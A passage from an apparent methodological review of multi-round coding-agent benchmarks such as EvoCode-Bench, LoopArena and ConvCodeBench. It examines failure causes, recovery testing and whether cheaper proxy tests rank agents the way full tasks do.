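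Shen and colleagues' failure labels are better evidence of inherited problems. Breaking behavior that had worked before accounted for 2.4% of failures in rounds that only added something new and 11.2% in rounds that corrected earlier behavior. In rounds that reversed an earlier requirement, as in `buildctl`, 14.9% of failures came from leaving the old behavior in place, but 72.3% were requirements the agent had missed. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* calls broken earlier behavior "the real bottleneck", which doesn't fit these figures.

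### Do requirements documents help?

The same summary says that agents that kept a persistent document of the requirements more than doubled their success, but the paper doesn't show this. In four of the 26 tasks, the designers, not the agents, chose to keep the requirements in a project file, which they updated between rounds. Persistent scores averaged 50.1 on these tasks and about 21 on the others.

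Shen and colleagues say four tasks are too few to support a causal conclusion. The four tasks may have been easier, and they were slightly shorter on average, which raises scores when one failure ends the run. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without the file, like the tests that change only an agent's record of past attempts.

### Testing recovery from a broken workspace

If an agent breaks its program in round 4, *EvoCode-Bench* stops the run, even though the agent might have repaired the program in round 5. Shen and colleagues recommend a separate test for recovery, and three other studies suggest how to build one.

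*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer applications. Each agent resumes from a point in one of its own failed runs, with the full history but no warning that anything is wrong, and can take up to 100 more steps. The evaluators give separate scores for recognizing the problem and for how much of the task the agent completes, so they can distinguish an agent that never notices the problem from one that notices it but can't fix it. But because the agents start from their own failures, they face different problems, and a strong agent that fails only on hard tasks may get a harder test than a weak one.

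*AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by starting two runs from identical copies of a broken workspace and conversation. It tells the agent in both runs that the earlier approach failed repeatedly, but lets only one return to an earlier point, which restores both the files and the conversation. The comparison therefore shows whether going back is more useful than repairing the current version.

An evaluator may also want to know whether a run was still recoverable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed coding runs up to successive points, applied the reference repair at each one, and reran the tests. If the repair works at step 20 but not at step 30, something the agent did in between prevented it from working. By a strict standard, only 7.6% of the coding cases were recoverable, compared with 87.4% in a set of telecom customer-service tasks.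 The coding share is very different under another reading of the results, and 7.6% is probably too low, because a reference repair can clash with the agent's edits even when a programmer could still fix the code by writing a new repair.

### When a cheaper test is good enough

Testing GPT-5.5 three times on all the full tasks costs about $8,300 at *LoopArena*'s prices. Task slices cost 60.6% less on average than full tasks and produced a similar ranking of the six controllers, with a rank correlation of 0.7353.

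With only six controllers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The first version of the study, with five controllers and 27 tasks, reported a correlation of 0.9747, so the correlation depends on which models and tasks the researchers include.

The agreement between slices and full tasks also comes entirely from the two weakest controllers, GLM and DeepSeek, which ranked last and second to last in both settings. For the other four, the correlation between the two settings is zero. Those four were within six successful runs of one another on full tasks, so there may have been no real order among them to detect.

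The single decisions predicted full-task rankings almost as well as the slices did, with a rank correlation of about 0.70, and running GPT-5.5 on them cost only $21.67, excluding the cost of building the questions. But they ranked Qwen3.6 last, so using them to screen out the two weakest controllers would have dropped a model that tied for third on full tasks.

A second way to save money is to replay old feedback. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a live coding benchmark in which GPT-4o comments on a model's program after each attempt. Its static version, *ConvCodeBench*, reuses recorded conversations with a weak model, CodeLlama-7B. At each turn, the tested model sees CodeLlama's latest program and the comments on it, and writes the next version. The turns don't depend on the tested model's earlier answers, so the evaluator can run them all at once without paying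 for new comments.

Han and colleagues chose CodeLlama, a weak model, because its programs still needed work in later turns. With expert-level comments, CodeLlama solved 55.2% of the problems after ten turns and GPT-4 solved 92.5%, so GPT-4's programs would have left little to fix. Across 16 models and five kinds of feedback, the rank correlations between the live and static versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

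These correlations are high, but the top models still ranked differently in the two versions. With complete test results and expert-level comments, GPT-4 solved the most problems in the live version, 92.5%, and GPT-4o was fifth with 86.2%. In the static version, GPT-4o was first with 84.7% and GPT-4 was fourth with 83.1%. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

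The static version also removes the inherited errors that *EvoCode-Bench* tries to measure. The tested model always repairs CodeLlama's program rather than its own, so a tendency to keep returning to its own bad ideas doesn't lower its score. The replay is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can use feedback, but a poor substitute for a long run in which the model has to work from its own earlier choices.

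In the published *EvoCode-Bench* scores, isolated and persistent results have a rank correlation of about 0.90 across the 13 agents, but the top three finish in a different order. When models range from very weak to very strong, almost any reasonable test will rank them in roughly the right order. So an evaluator choosing between the best few should calculate the correlation for models of that quality alone.

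Cheap tests are therefore best for ruling out weak candidates, but this saves money only if they rule out enough. Running all six *LoopArena* controllers on the full tasks costs about $29,800. Running all six on slices first, then only the best four on the full tasks, costs about $30,700.
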